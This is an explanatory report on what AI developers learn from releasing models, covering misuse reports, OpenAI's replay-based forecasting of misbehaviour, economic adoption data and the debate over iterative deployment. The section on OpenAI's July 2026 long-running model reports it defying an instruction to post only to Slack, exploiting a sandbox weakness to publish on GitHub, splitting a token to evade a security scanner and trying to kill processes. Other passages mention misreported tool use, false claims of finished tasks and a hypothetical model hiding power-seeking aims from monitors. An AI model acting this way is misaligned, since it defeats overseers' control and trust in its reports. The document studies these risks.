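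Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven areas of misuse, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes the cyberattacks as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". Anthropic chose the report's cases because they were notable, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like.

Apart from one case of distillation, all the misuse in that report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos. A developer can therefore learn a lot about attackers without giving them its best model. Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos and points to the safeguards on those models. But it would have reported the same finding if such activity had gone undetected.

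### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has developed a way to learn from real conversations before it releases a model. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from people who allowed their data to be used for improving models, and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the unreleased model write the next answer. Automatic graders then checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about the use of a tool, and a separate automated search looked for new kinds. After release, the team ran the same graders on real traffic to check the accuracy of its forecasts.

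OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate of a behavior were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

The method was most useful when a new model behaved differently from the last one. Among misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, against 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and for GPT-5.4 the method was no better overall than assuming that no rate would change. OpenAI revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but finalised them before looking at the results.

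GPT-5.1 introduced a fault that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. In hindsight, the replays would have exposed it before release. But the method underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would do the same, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers when the true rate was 35.2. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the replay software and the real ChatGPT.

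Replays at this scale cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, so they would miss the wrong dose in the leaflet. They also test only one answer at a time, and the main study left out business customers and conversations with attached files.

Agents are harder to replay because their work depends on files and websites that keep changing. Letting an untested model act on real systems could also cause the harm the developer is trying to predict. OpenAI instead had another model imitate those systems' responses. In an experiment with about 120,000 records of its employees using a coding agent, the imitation became realistic enough that an automated judge mistook it for the real record 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

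A developer may be able to forecast misbehaviour without data from its own recent users. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 to forecast misbehaviour by GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of less than three on average. But errors for misbehaviour linked to agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, were about 37 times as large as for other misbehaviour. WildChat contains few agent tasks.

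For ordinary chat, conversations with older models can reveal many of a new model's faults. This method still depends on people having used the older models, and their conversations become less useful as people find new things to do with AI.

### The long-running model of July 2026

In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff a general-purpose model for long tasks that also disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in mathematics. According to the company's July account, earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

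In one case, the model worked on a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its users had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat system. The model instead followed the challenge's instructions to submit results on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it away from outside systems, and then published its results.

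OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 later found the submission during someone else's evaluation, built on it and credited it.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. A security scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a code that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them only when the program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

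OpenAI paused access and turned these incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to retain instructions over longer runs. It built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable even when a person would never have approved the result. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to check it.

OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier tasks with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. The company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of its safeguards over the next several weeks.

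OpenAI could discover all of this without the public using the model. The model often persisted when it met an obstacle, so a few long tasks were enough to expose the problem. Close monitoring also made q far higher than it would be among ordinary customers. The GitHub submission happened during an evaluation, but the benchmark score alone would not have exposed the escape. OpenAI needed the new model, realistic tasks and people who checked what it had done.

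The case provides much less evidence about faults that appear once in a million requests, or about strangers trying to cause harm. OpenAI presents it as support for iterative deployment, but the deployment was entirely internal.

### Strengths that users found

Discovering that GPT-3 could write code did not require opening the model to everyone. OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to write programs, but InfoQ (2021) reports that the company found in its own experiments that GPT-3 could produce simple ones from short descriptions, and went on to build Codex from it. Users in the closed beta soon explored the same ability, and Tech Brew (2020) describes them posting examples of GPT-3's output, including computer code, that spread widely online.

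After OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, members of the public drew attention to another skill, working out where a photo was taken. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos* reports that people were trying this within days. The models were so good at it that showing off the results became a social media trend. The skill also raised fears that a stalker could use an ordinary holiday photo to find someone.

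OpenAI's safety report on the two models did not mention this use, according to Tech Edition (2025). In a reply quoted in PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo, Is There Any Hope for Vacation* (2025), the company said the models' visual reasoning could help identify locations in an emergency, and that it had trained them to refuse requests for private information. OpenAI may have known about the skill beforehand, but outsiders could not have learned of it from the report.

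A later model can also lose a strength that users have found, and a company that does not measure that skill may not notice the loss. The investigative group Bellingcat tested how well many models could identify where photographs were taken. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that GPT-5 was less accurate than some of OpenAI's earlier models. Two versions of GPT-5 mistook a beach in the Dutch town of Noordwijk for one in France. OpenAI had meanwhile removed the option to select o4-mini-high, one of the models that had done better.

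Customers can also show that a model is useful for reasons its developer did not have in mind. OpenAI originally created InstructGPT as part of its research on making models do what people intend, not for commercial reasons. Once both were available, developers overwhelmingly preferred it to the original GPT-3. It stayed on task better, and they spent less effort finding the right wording for a request.

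### Harms that usage records do not show

Developers never learn of some harms. A patient who takes the wrong dose because of a mistranslated leaflet may not connect the illness with the translation. People who enjoy flattery have little reason to complain about it, and early users gave GPT-4o's sycophantic update favourable ratings. A criminal can divide a project among several companies' models so that each company sees only an innocent part. Even a complete record of a conversation leaves out what the person did afterwards.

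Harms that develop slowly are difficult to find in individual answers. OpenAI looked for emotional reliance on a chatbot, among other problems, in its replays, but the graders judged only the final answer in each conversation. Someone could become dependent over many months without receiving an answer that a grader would reject.

Other slow harms affect people who don't use the model. In 2022, OpenAI gave the example of automated copywriting, which can help the businesses that use it while making online information worse for everyone. To measure such an effect, researchers would have to compare places or groups with and without the technology, which becomes harder as more people adopt it.

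Behaviour that appears only in rare, high-stakes situations is the hardest to learn about through use. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has a 9.5% chance of appearing when a million conversations are replayed. Some situations may never have occurred before, so no earlier conversation would contain them. A model could handle millions of office tasks well and still act dangerously the first time an engineer relies on it during an emergency at a power station. A developer that waited for real use to reveal this fault would learn of it from an accident. Williams and colleagues therefore want developers to keep using stress tests designed for extreme cases, even though GPT-5.2 could recognise nearly all the traditional tests they tried.

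## How wide use changes the economy and society

A developer gets fees, training data and fault reports directly from its model's users. Wide use also changes how people work and how the institutions around them operate. These changes take longer and nobody controls them, but they affect how much AI a country buys and what its laws allow developers to do.

### The steps between a model and a changed economy

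Suppose a developer invents a model that reasons well about legal questions. The developer releases it through an API, a software company uses it to build a legal research tool, and a law firm buys the tool. Economists call this last step adoption. The firm may still work much as it did before. It begins to reorganise when its partners decide that two lawyers can do research that used to take five, change how they train junior staff and start charging fixed fees. If enough firms do the same, legal advice becomes cheaper across the country, and the change appears in statistics on prices, jobs and productivity.

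The software company and the law firm both need access to the model, so adoption and reorganisation normally depend on release. But a developer could design a drug with a model it never released, and patients would benefit without using AI themselves. A developer working alone would still struggle to discover how law firms, farms and schools should each use a model.

Releasing a model doesn't guarantee that the later steps will follow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientist Narayanan points to a "big gap between models and products" and says that testing a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful. People may use even a useful product for years without changing their old habits.

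Not every user needs direct access to the model. A developer could license its model only to a legal software company, and thousands of law firms would still get the company's tool. But choosing customers in advance is as hard here as it is when the goal is revenue.

### Why gains can come years after the spending

Economists call steam power and electricity general-purpose technologies, and *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) counts AI among them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain in an earlier summary of their work that such technologies spread widely, keep improving and lead to further inventions. They also require large investments beyond the technology itself.

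Factory electrification is the standard example. Many early owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The big gains came decades later, after engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

When firms adopt AI, much of their investment goes into staff training, new procedures and custom software. National accounts measure these poorly, so firms seem to be spending time and money and getting nothing for it. When the investment pays off, output rises, but the statistics still leave out the investment behind it. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and later grows too fast, so its graph resembles the letter J.

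Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. In the first year with AI, ten of them stop making goods to redesign the work. The firm gives up $1 million of sales, and the new procedures are worth the same amount. In the second year, all 100 employees make goods, and each produces $115,000.

| | Sales | Sales per employee | Per employee, counting the new procedures |
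|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $10.0 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| First year | $9.0 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| Second year | $11.5 million | $115,000 | $115,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then jumps by 28%. With the new procedures included, it stays level and then rises by 15%.

The effect can be large. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted US total factor productivity, the output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain, for investments of this kind in computer hardware, software and research. Their estimate was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, they judged that AI's effects were "small but growing".

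The J-curve also makes disappointing results hard to interpret. At the end of the first year, a firm that has built something valuable and a firm that has wasted its money both report sales of $90,000 per employee. Anyone who expects AI to pay off can say the gains are still to come. To test this claim, researchers need to know what firms are spending on reorganisation. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026) reports that the US Census Bureau has begun asking firms about training, changes to workflows and new technology investments.

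### What people do with chatbots

The largest study of consumer use is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI economists and academic colleagues. They used an automated system designed to protect privacy to sort a representative sample of conversations by topic. Nearly 80% were about practical guidance, information or writing. By July 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's launch, about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. The study also found that an early gap in use between men and women had narrowed dramatically and that use was growing faster in lower-income countries.

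Help with writing was the most common request at work, accounting for 40% of work-related messages in June 2025, according to the study's figures as reported in National Review. In about two thirds of all writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they supplied. About 10% of all messages were requests for tutoring or teaching, and only 4.2% concerned programming. The study covered the consumer product, so it left out programmers who use OpenAI's models through other companies' software.

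Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) sampled Claude conversations every hour and used a model to classify what each one produced. Explanations made up 17% of outputs, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. About 35% of conversations were personal on weekdays and just under half at weekends.

People handed over more of the work in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, than in the chat products. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in chat but one human prompt in Claude Code. The design of the product probably matters more than the model, because the gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. The model could still explain part of the difference, since Opus, one of Anthropic's most capable models, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions and only 10% of chats.

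Countries with formal access to AI also use it at very different rates. Claude use per working-age person is 6.4 times the world average in Australia and 0.14 times the average in Haiti, according to El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude*. Australia's rate is therefore about 46 times Haiti's.

### Counting the firms that use AI

The Census Bureau sends a survey to about 200,000 US businesses every two weeks. In results from early to mid-October 2026, 24.6% said they had used AI in some part of the business during the previous two weeks.

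The next survey put the share at 24.2%, but the Bureau had changed the question. After an executive order from President Trump, it asked about "Super Intelligence", with a note that the term replaced artificial intelligence. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms that didn't know whether they used it rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from about 27% to 28%. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase in "do not know" answers, but the small fall in the overall share is poor evidence that firms are giving up AI.

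An earlier change had a much larger effect. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and about 10% of firms said yes. When it broadened the question to any business function, 17.3% did, according to the think tank EIG. If a chart joined the two series, most of the jump would come from the change in wording.

Large firms use AI most. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) averaged six surveys up to 4 October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of firms with five to nine. Firms with one to four employees were slightly ahead of those with five to nine, at 23.3%.

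Other surveys produce far higher numbers, partly because they count different things. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared several from late 2025. In the Census survey, 18% of firms used AI. In a survey of individuals, 41% of the labour force used generative AI. In a survey of executives, 78% of firms used AI of any kind, with larger employers given more weight. Weighting explains only part of the gap, since *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) weighted the Census answers by employment and got 32%.

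Business use of AI has grown similarly in Britain. Among firms with at least ten employees, the share using AI rose from around 12% in September 2023 to around 35% in June 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics.

A firm that says it uses AI may still have changed very little. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of US adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses. It found that 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). These owners had chosen to take a business course, so they are probably keener on new tools than most.

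### More work done, little more profit

Many companies use AI, but few have reported an effect on their results so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. More than two thirds of the executives used AI themselves, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

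The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. That would be a real gain, but a small one compared with AI companies' claims. Executives may also be poor judges of work they don't do themselves.

Small businesses are more positive, but more of them use AI than report a financial benefit from it. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 74% used AI at least occasionally. Only 44% said its financial effect had been positive, and 27% had seen no effect so far.

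One possible reason is that a large gain in one task can lead to a smaller gain in what customers receive. Suppose a team takes ten days to release software, spending four writing code and six deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it. If AI makes coding four times as fast, coding takes one day and the release takes seven, so the team can complete about 43% more releases in the same time. To gain much more, it would have to speed up the other six days of work, which means reorganising. The extra software also doesn't help if customers don't want it.

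Anthropic's own staff have run into a similar limit. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the company told investors each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Yet Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the company's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to give instructions or approval. Lines of code are also a poor measure of value, since an agent can write a long program where a short one would do.

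### The dispute over young workers

Overall employment has changed little, but some economists think AI is already making it harder to start a career. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used US payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs.

Critics doubt that AI is the main cause of the decline in junior hiring. Technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and early 2022, and US interest rates began rising months before ChatGPT appeared. Both could have reduced junior hiring in programming, which is also one of the occupations most exposed to AI. In 2025, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations they studied.

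Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen had tried to address part of this criticism by comparing workers within the same firm and by repeating the analysis without technology companies. The within-firm comparison removes the effect of anything that influences all of a company's staff equally, but it would not remove the effect of higher interest rates if they led a company to cut its junior programmers first. The Danish study covers a period before agents could do long programming tasks.

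Firms' own reports suggest how employment among young people could fall without many layoffs. Small businesses in the PYMNTS survey were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay someone off. Skipped hires would barely affect people who already have jobs, but would leave fewer openings for people looking for their first. At Anthropic, the junior share of technical hiring fell from 27% to 9%, but its workforce was growing fast, so it may not have hired fewer young people.

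Job losses also seem to depend on how far a firm reorganises. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more functions, or investing more in changing their operations, were more likely to report employment decreases. Once they accounted for both, workers' use of AI for individual tasks was not significantly linked to employment decreases. The study cannot establish cause, because a firm that already planned to shrink might invest in AI to help it do so.

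### The argument that society adapts through exposure

OpenAI has long argued that people need to use AI to adapt to it. Its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that a gradual transition would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what was happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, adjust the economy and put regulation in place. Releasing models in steps may also make AI safer to develop, but that is a separate argument.

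For example, a teacher who has never seen a chatbot write an essay has no reason to stop setting essays as homework. Once half the class hands in fluent, similar work, the school has to decide what it will allow and may move some writing into the classroom. A report warning that chatbots would soon write essays might have led a few schools to prepare, but probably not most.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which AI capabilities exist or how widely they have spread. In its account, dangerous use of AI causes an initial harm and then a wider impact, and society can intervene before each of these three stages.

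In one example from Bernardi and colleagues, a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails that trick employees into revealing passwords. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding staff names and contact details, which the researchers call avoidance. Defence means stopping the emails from working, for instance by training staff and letting very few people open sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, a remedy limits the damage. For example, the company might have planted false documents on its servers so a foreign buyer couldn't tell which stolen designs were real.

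The same scheme applies to elections. A country could make it a crime to interfere with voting, label the origin of genuine videos so that voters can spot fakes, and in extreme cases hold the election again.

Bernardi and colleagues think adaptation is necessary because capabilities spread whatever one developer does. The computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 needed. Withholding a model therefore delays the spread of its capabilities, and how much the delay helps depends on what others do in the meantime.

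Restrictions on AI models block good uses along with bad ones. Removing a model's knowledge of viruses might hinder a terrorist, but it would also hinder a student or a scientist working on a vaccine. A society with better defences against disease could accept the risk of leaving more of that knowledge in.

This supports only part of OpenAI's argument. Bernardi and colleagues say that adaptation can be proactive as well as reactive, and few of the measures in their examples require the public to have the model first. A bank that hears a cloned voice in a private demonstration can stop using voice recognition to identify customers before fraudsters have the tool. Legislators can write rules in advance for rerunning a corrupted election.

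Exposure is most useful where nobody knows in advance what will need to change. A bank with a known weakness can fix it after seeing one example. A school can learn from a demonstration that chatbots write essays, but it can't learn which pupils will use a chatbot to avoid learning and which will use it as a tutor until they have one. The school then has to work out new habits, which requires many people using a real product over months, though probably not the newest one.

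### When exposure does harm

Bernardi and colleagues count road deaths among their cases of successful adaptation. Pedestrian deaths in Britain fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns. But many people had died before others learned how to prevent such deaths, and most of those killed had no say in how fast cars spread. If society adapts to AI in the same way, much of the harm will happen before people learn how to prevent it.

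Wide use of AI can harm people who may never have used it. People have already used models whose weights are public to make fake sexual images of others without their consent. Small businesses that frequently use AI estimate that they lose 7% of their revenue because customers use AI instead of their services. These businesses also save money by using AI, but a translator who refuses to use it can lose customers in the same way without those savings.

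Withholding a model also imposes a choice on people. Someone who can't afford a tutor might gain a great deal from a free one, and OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* argues that access to AI should be treated as "a basic right". But those benefits don't compensate a translator who loses work to AI. A case for release based on total benefit would be stronger if the people who gain compensated those who lose, and no developer can arrange that alone.

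Wide use can also make a harmful practice harder to stop. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) reports a US Chamber of Commerce survey in which 78% of small businesses that use AI said that limiting access would slow their growth, and 75% said it would hurt their profits. The Chamber lobbies for business, so it has an interest in the result, but the point is plausible. A government that finds a serious problem in a widely used model will face opposition from people who have built their work around it, which it would mostly avoid if the model had not yet been released.

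Society can also learn more slowly than the technology changes. Nearly four years after ChatGPT's launch, about 74% of the AI-using business owners in the Goldman Sachs survey still had no formal policy on how employees may use AI. A business can write such a policy in an afternoon, but a country needs years to change how it trains young people or supports those who lose work, and developers release new models every few months.

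To estimate how much support people might need, economists at Anthropic and elsewhere modelled the US economy in 2030 under three sets of assumptions, which they do not present as forecasts. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026).

| Scenario for 2030 | GDP compared with no AI | Share of income going to wages | Unemployment among office and professional workers |
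|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | +8.3% | 56.1% | 4.5% |
| Extreme | +32.4% | 45.2% | 17.9% |

Wages now make up about 60% of income. In a milder third scenario, AI affects a fifth of the economy's tasks and does a fifth of the work it could do within them, or about 4% of all work. GDP is only 1.6% higher as a result, so the gains depend heavily on the speed of adoption. In the extreme scenario, compensating those who lose would take transfers of roughly 9% of GDP, comparable to Social Security and Medicare combined. The economists write that transfers on this scale "have no precedent".

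### Is AI a normal technology?

Society will have more time for all this if AI spreads slowly, as Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor expect. They separate the invention of a method from innovation, which turns it into useful products, and from diffusion into wide use. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, they consider most advances in generative AI so far to be inventions, with diffusion still a distant goal. Organisations change slowly, and they have good reason to be careful where a mistake could kill someone or cost a lot of money. A better model does not shorten a hospital's safety review or lead a law firm's partners to change how they charge.

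Much of the evidence on firms fits this view. Executives who use AI for an hour and a half a week haven't reorganized their companies around it. But adoption has been fast. Anyone with a phone could open ChatGPT on the day it launched, without the wires and new machines that electricity required.

The more serious challenge is that AI may change the process of diffusion itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, quotes their rejection of "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future". Yet an AI agent can already write the custom software that a firm needs to use AI, and a more capable one might redesign the firm's procedures or train its staff. Electric motors could not help in this way, so people had to rearrange factories themselves. A new company could also start with agents doing most of the work and take customers from older firms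 that were slow to change.

Slow adoption across the economy might not slow AI development much, because developers can adopt their own models quickly. Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and that each version helps build the next. If that process sped up enough, models could improve dramatically while most hospitals and law firms were still testing them.

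How much of the remaining human work AI can take over therefore matters more than how many firms use it. Anthropic's agents spend most of their time waiting for people, even though the company has strong reasons to remove the delay. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view for now. If the waiting fell sharply while the quality of the work held up, their view would look much weaker. Surveys that ask firms only whether they use AI would not detect the change.

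### How the effects return to developers

Demand for a model is stronger when customers reorganise around it. A company that uses a chatbot for occasional emails can cancel next month, but one that has trained its staff and rewritten its procedures around a model will usually keep paying. Some evidence comes from Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineers' work. Its head of AI products told Inc. Russia that many large companies have built their routines around Anthropic's tools, and that switching is difficult and expensive, partly because rival agents handle instruction files differently. The customers' investment thus protects Anthropic from competitors, even when one releases a strong model.

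That demand still depends on results. Jellyfish's customers increased their spending on coding agents tenfold in 2026, to about 2% of their engineering costs, but most Fortune 500 companies have yet to see a noticeable effect from AI. Anthropic has introduced reports that show managers what their teams produced with Claude and what it cost. These should help customers find the uses worth paying for, and may also lead them to cancel the rest.

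Other companies add to a model's value by building products on it. When the law firm in the earlier example pays for a research tool, part of that money goes to the model's developer, which did not have to learn how lawyers work. Few software companies would build such a tool on a model if they couldn't rely on having access to it.

Wide use also gives developers political allies. Business owners who depend on AI have reason to oppose limits on it. In the Chamber of Commerce survey, six in ten small businesses worried about the cost of lawsuits and of complying with different state privacy and AI laws. A single national law would suit these businesses, and developers too if it were lenient.

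Public opinion could lead to taxes on AI or limits on its use. In August 2026, Anthropic asked nearly 11,000 US adults what they expected AI to do to the economy and fed their answers into its economic model. The median answer matched the "substantial" scenario, in which the country grows richer but wages make up a smaller share of income. People who expect this have a reason to vote for such measures.

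Using AI might make people more favourable to it. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 regular users of Claude, and those who delegated the most were the most optimistic about their own pay and job prospects. Enthusiasts may delegate more to begin with, though the result held when Anthropic accounted for how long people had used Claude. The sample was also far from typical, since only 12% were women and about 30% worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees. Even so, over a third of these users thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing their job within a year.

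## Whether gradual public release makes development safer

OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment is meant to give society time to adapt, and the company also argues that gradual release makes AI safer to develop. On this view, a developer that keeps its models private until they are very powerful takes a greater risk than one that releases weaker versions along the way.

In its 2023 essay, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to deploy weaker systems first to minimise "one shot to get it right" situations on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI generally smarter than humans. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), it went further and claimed that, if progress is continuous, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

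The argument has five premises. Capability has to grow in steps small enough for people to learn from each one. Developers have to be able to fix what goes wrong after a release. What they learn has to apply to the next model, and they have to act on it even when doing so is expensive or slows them down. Finally, society has to get more time to prepare than it would have without the releases.

### How large the steps are

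OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. By 2025 it saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, a developer can prepare for its next model by studying the current one.

Mowshowitz disputes this in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He agrees that releasing models is helpful for now, but expects "phase changes", points at which precautions that worked for earlier models stop working or no longer match the danger. He thinks GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 may each have been a phase change, and that the most important ones are still to come.

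Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raises a related doubt in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). He says iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time, but some of OpenAI's new systems could differ a lot from earlier ones.

A developer can partly address this by taking smaller steps, for instance by releasing intermediate versions. The evidence on step size is mixed. Many of the faults OpenAI tracked were about as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2. But OpenAI's model for long tasks often looked for ways around restrictions that had usually stopped earlier models, and nobody could have learned this by watching the earlier models stop.

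The time between releases also matters. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. If people need six months to understand a model's faults, a developer that has sped up this much makes about twice as much progress in that time as it did before.

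### What a developer can undo

A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published. OpenAI took about a day to roll back the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. But a rollback doesn't recover a stolen password or reverse a decision someone made on the model's advice.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Nolan that gradual releases may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully dealt with them. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Mowshowitz's worst case is a model powerful enough to escape its developer's control, because the developer could then no longer switch it off. He argues that being very unsure whether a model is safe is a strange reason to release it.

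OpenAI accepts that some future models may be too risky to release widely. It says it might test such models in controlled settings, limit them to trusted users, or release tools that the AI developed instead of the AI itself. That would avoid many irreversible harms. However, the company would have to recognise the danger before release, and it releases models partly to discover dangers that its tests miss. Mowshowitz therefore thinks iterative deployment works only if developers also use it to find out when to stop.

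### Models that behave well until they are powerful

Lessons from one model may not apply to the next, even if both behave well in public. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its training has produced a model that would seize power if it could, but behaves well while people can still correct it. The model then handles a billion requests without a serious incident. A trustworthy model would have produced the same record, so the chance is still 10%, and another billion requests wouldn't change it.

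This model is hypothetical. It would have to know when people could still stop it, which is harder than telling a test from real use, something GPT-5.2 could do. A defender of gradual release can also reply that a weak model with bad aims would probably reveal them. OpenAI's model for long tasks wrote openly that it was splitting up a token to get past a security scanner. Developers will get a warning if models misbehave clumsily before they can do it well, but they may not if models learn to hide their aims first.

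OpenAI itself describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It relies on several layers of protection, including safety training, testing and monitoring, so a serious failure would occur only if all of them failed. If there were five layers and each failed independently 10% of the time, all five would fail in one case out of 100,000.

Mowshowitz doubts that the layers would be independent when it matters most. A model capable enough to fool the tests could probably fool the monitors too. He suggests treating the four layers after training as at most one extra chance. In the example, that would raise the rate of complete failure to one in 100.

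### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI and one of its former policy leaders disagree about what the company's history shows. In its 2025 text, OpenAI cited its decision to withhold GPT-2 as an example of its earlier outlook, under which developers treated current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Mowshowitz quoted a version with "disproportionate" instead of "outsized", so the company seems to have softened its wording.

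Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, was closely involved in the GPT-2 release. In posts that Nolan quotes, he accused the company of rewriting history. He wrote that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had published the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one. He also denied that anyone's caution had depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

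The record mostly supports Brundage. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, and The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* quotes its reason at the time for holding back: people might use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. That could be a problem whether AGI arrives suddenly or gradually. But GPT-2 was a staged release of a single generation, whereas OpenAI now also uses each generation to prepare for the next.

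GPT-2 turned out to do little harm, but this doesn't settle whether the caution was excessive. Suppose that releasing a model immediately has a 5% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and that a delay costs $1 million and prevents the harm. The delay is worth it, because it avoids an expected loss of $5 million. But 95% of the time there would have been no harm to prevent, and the delay would look like a mistake afterwards. Brundage acknowledged that, in hindsight, releasing GPT-2 immediately would probably have been fine, but did not think this made it responsible given what people knew in 2019.

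Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time and later joined Anthropic, drew another lesson, that a forecast about AI can be right about what will happen but wrong about when (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Willison adds that training a GPT-2-class model from scratch now costs around $20, so OpenAI could not have kept the capability from others for long.

Brundage worried more about the future. He thought OpenAI was setting a burden of proof that required overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to hold back a model. Without that evidence, the company would "just keep shipping". Iterative deployment doesn't specify how much evidence should stop a release, so one company could stop at the first serious warning and another could wait for an accident, and both would be following the policy.

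### Release and competitive pressure

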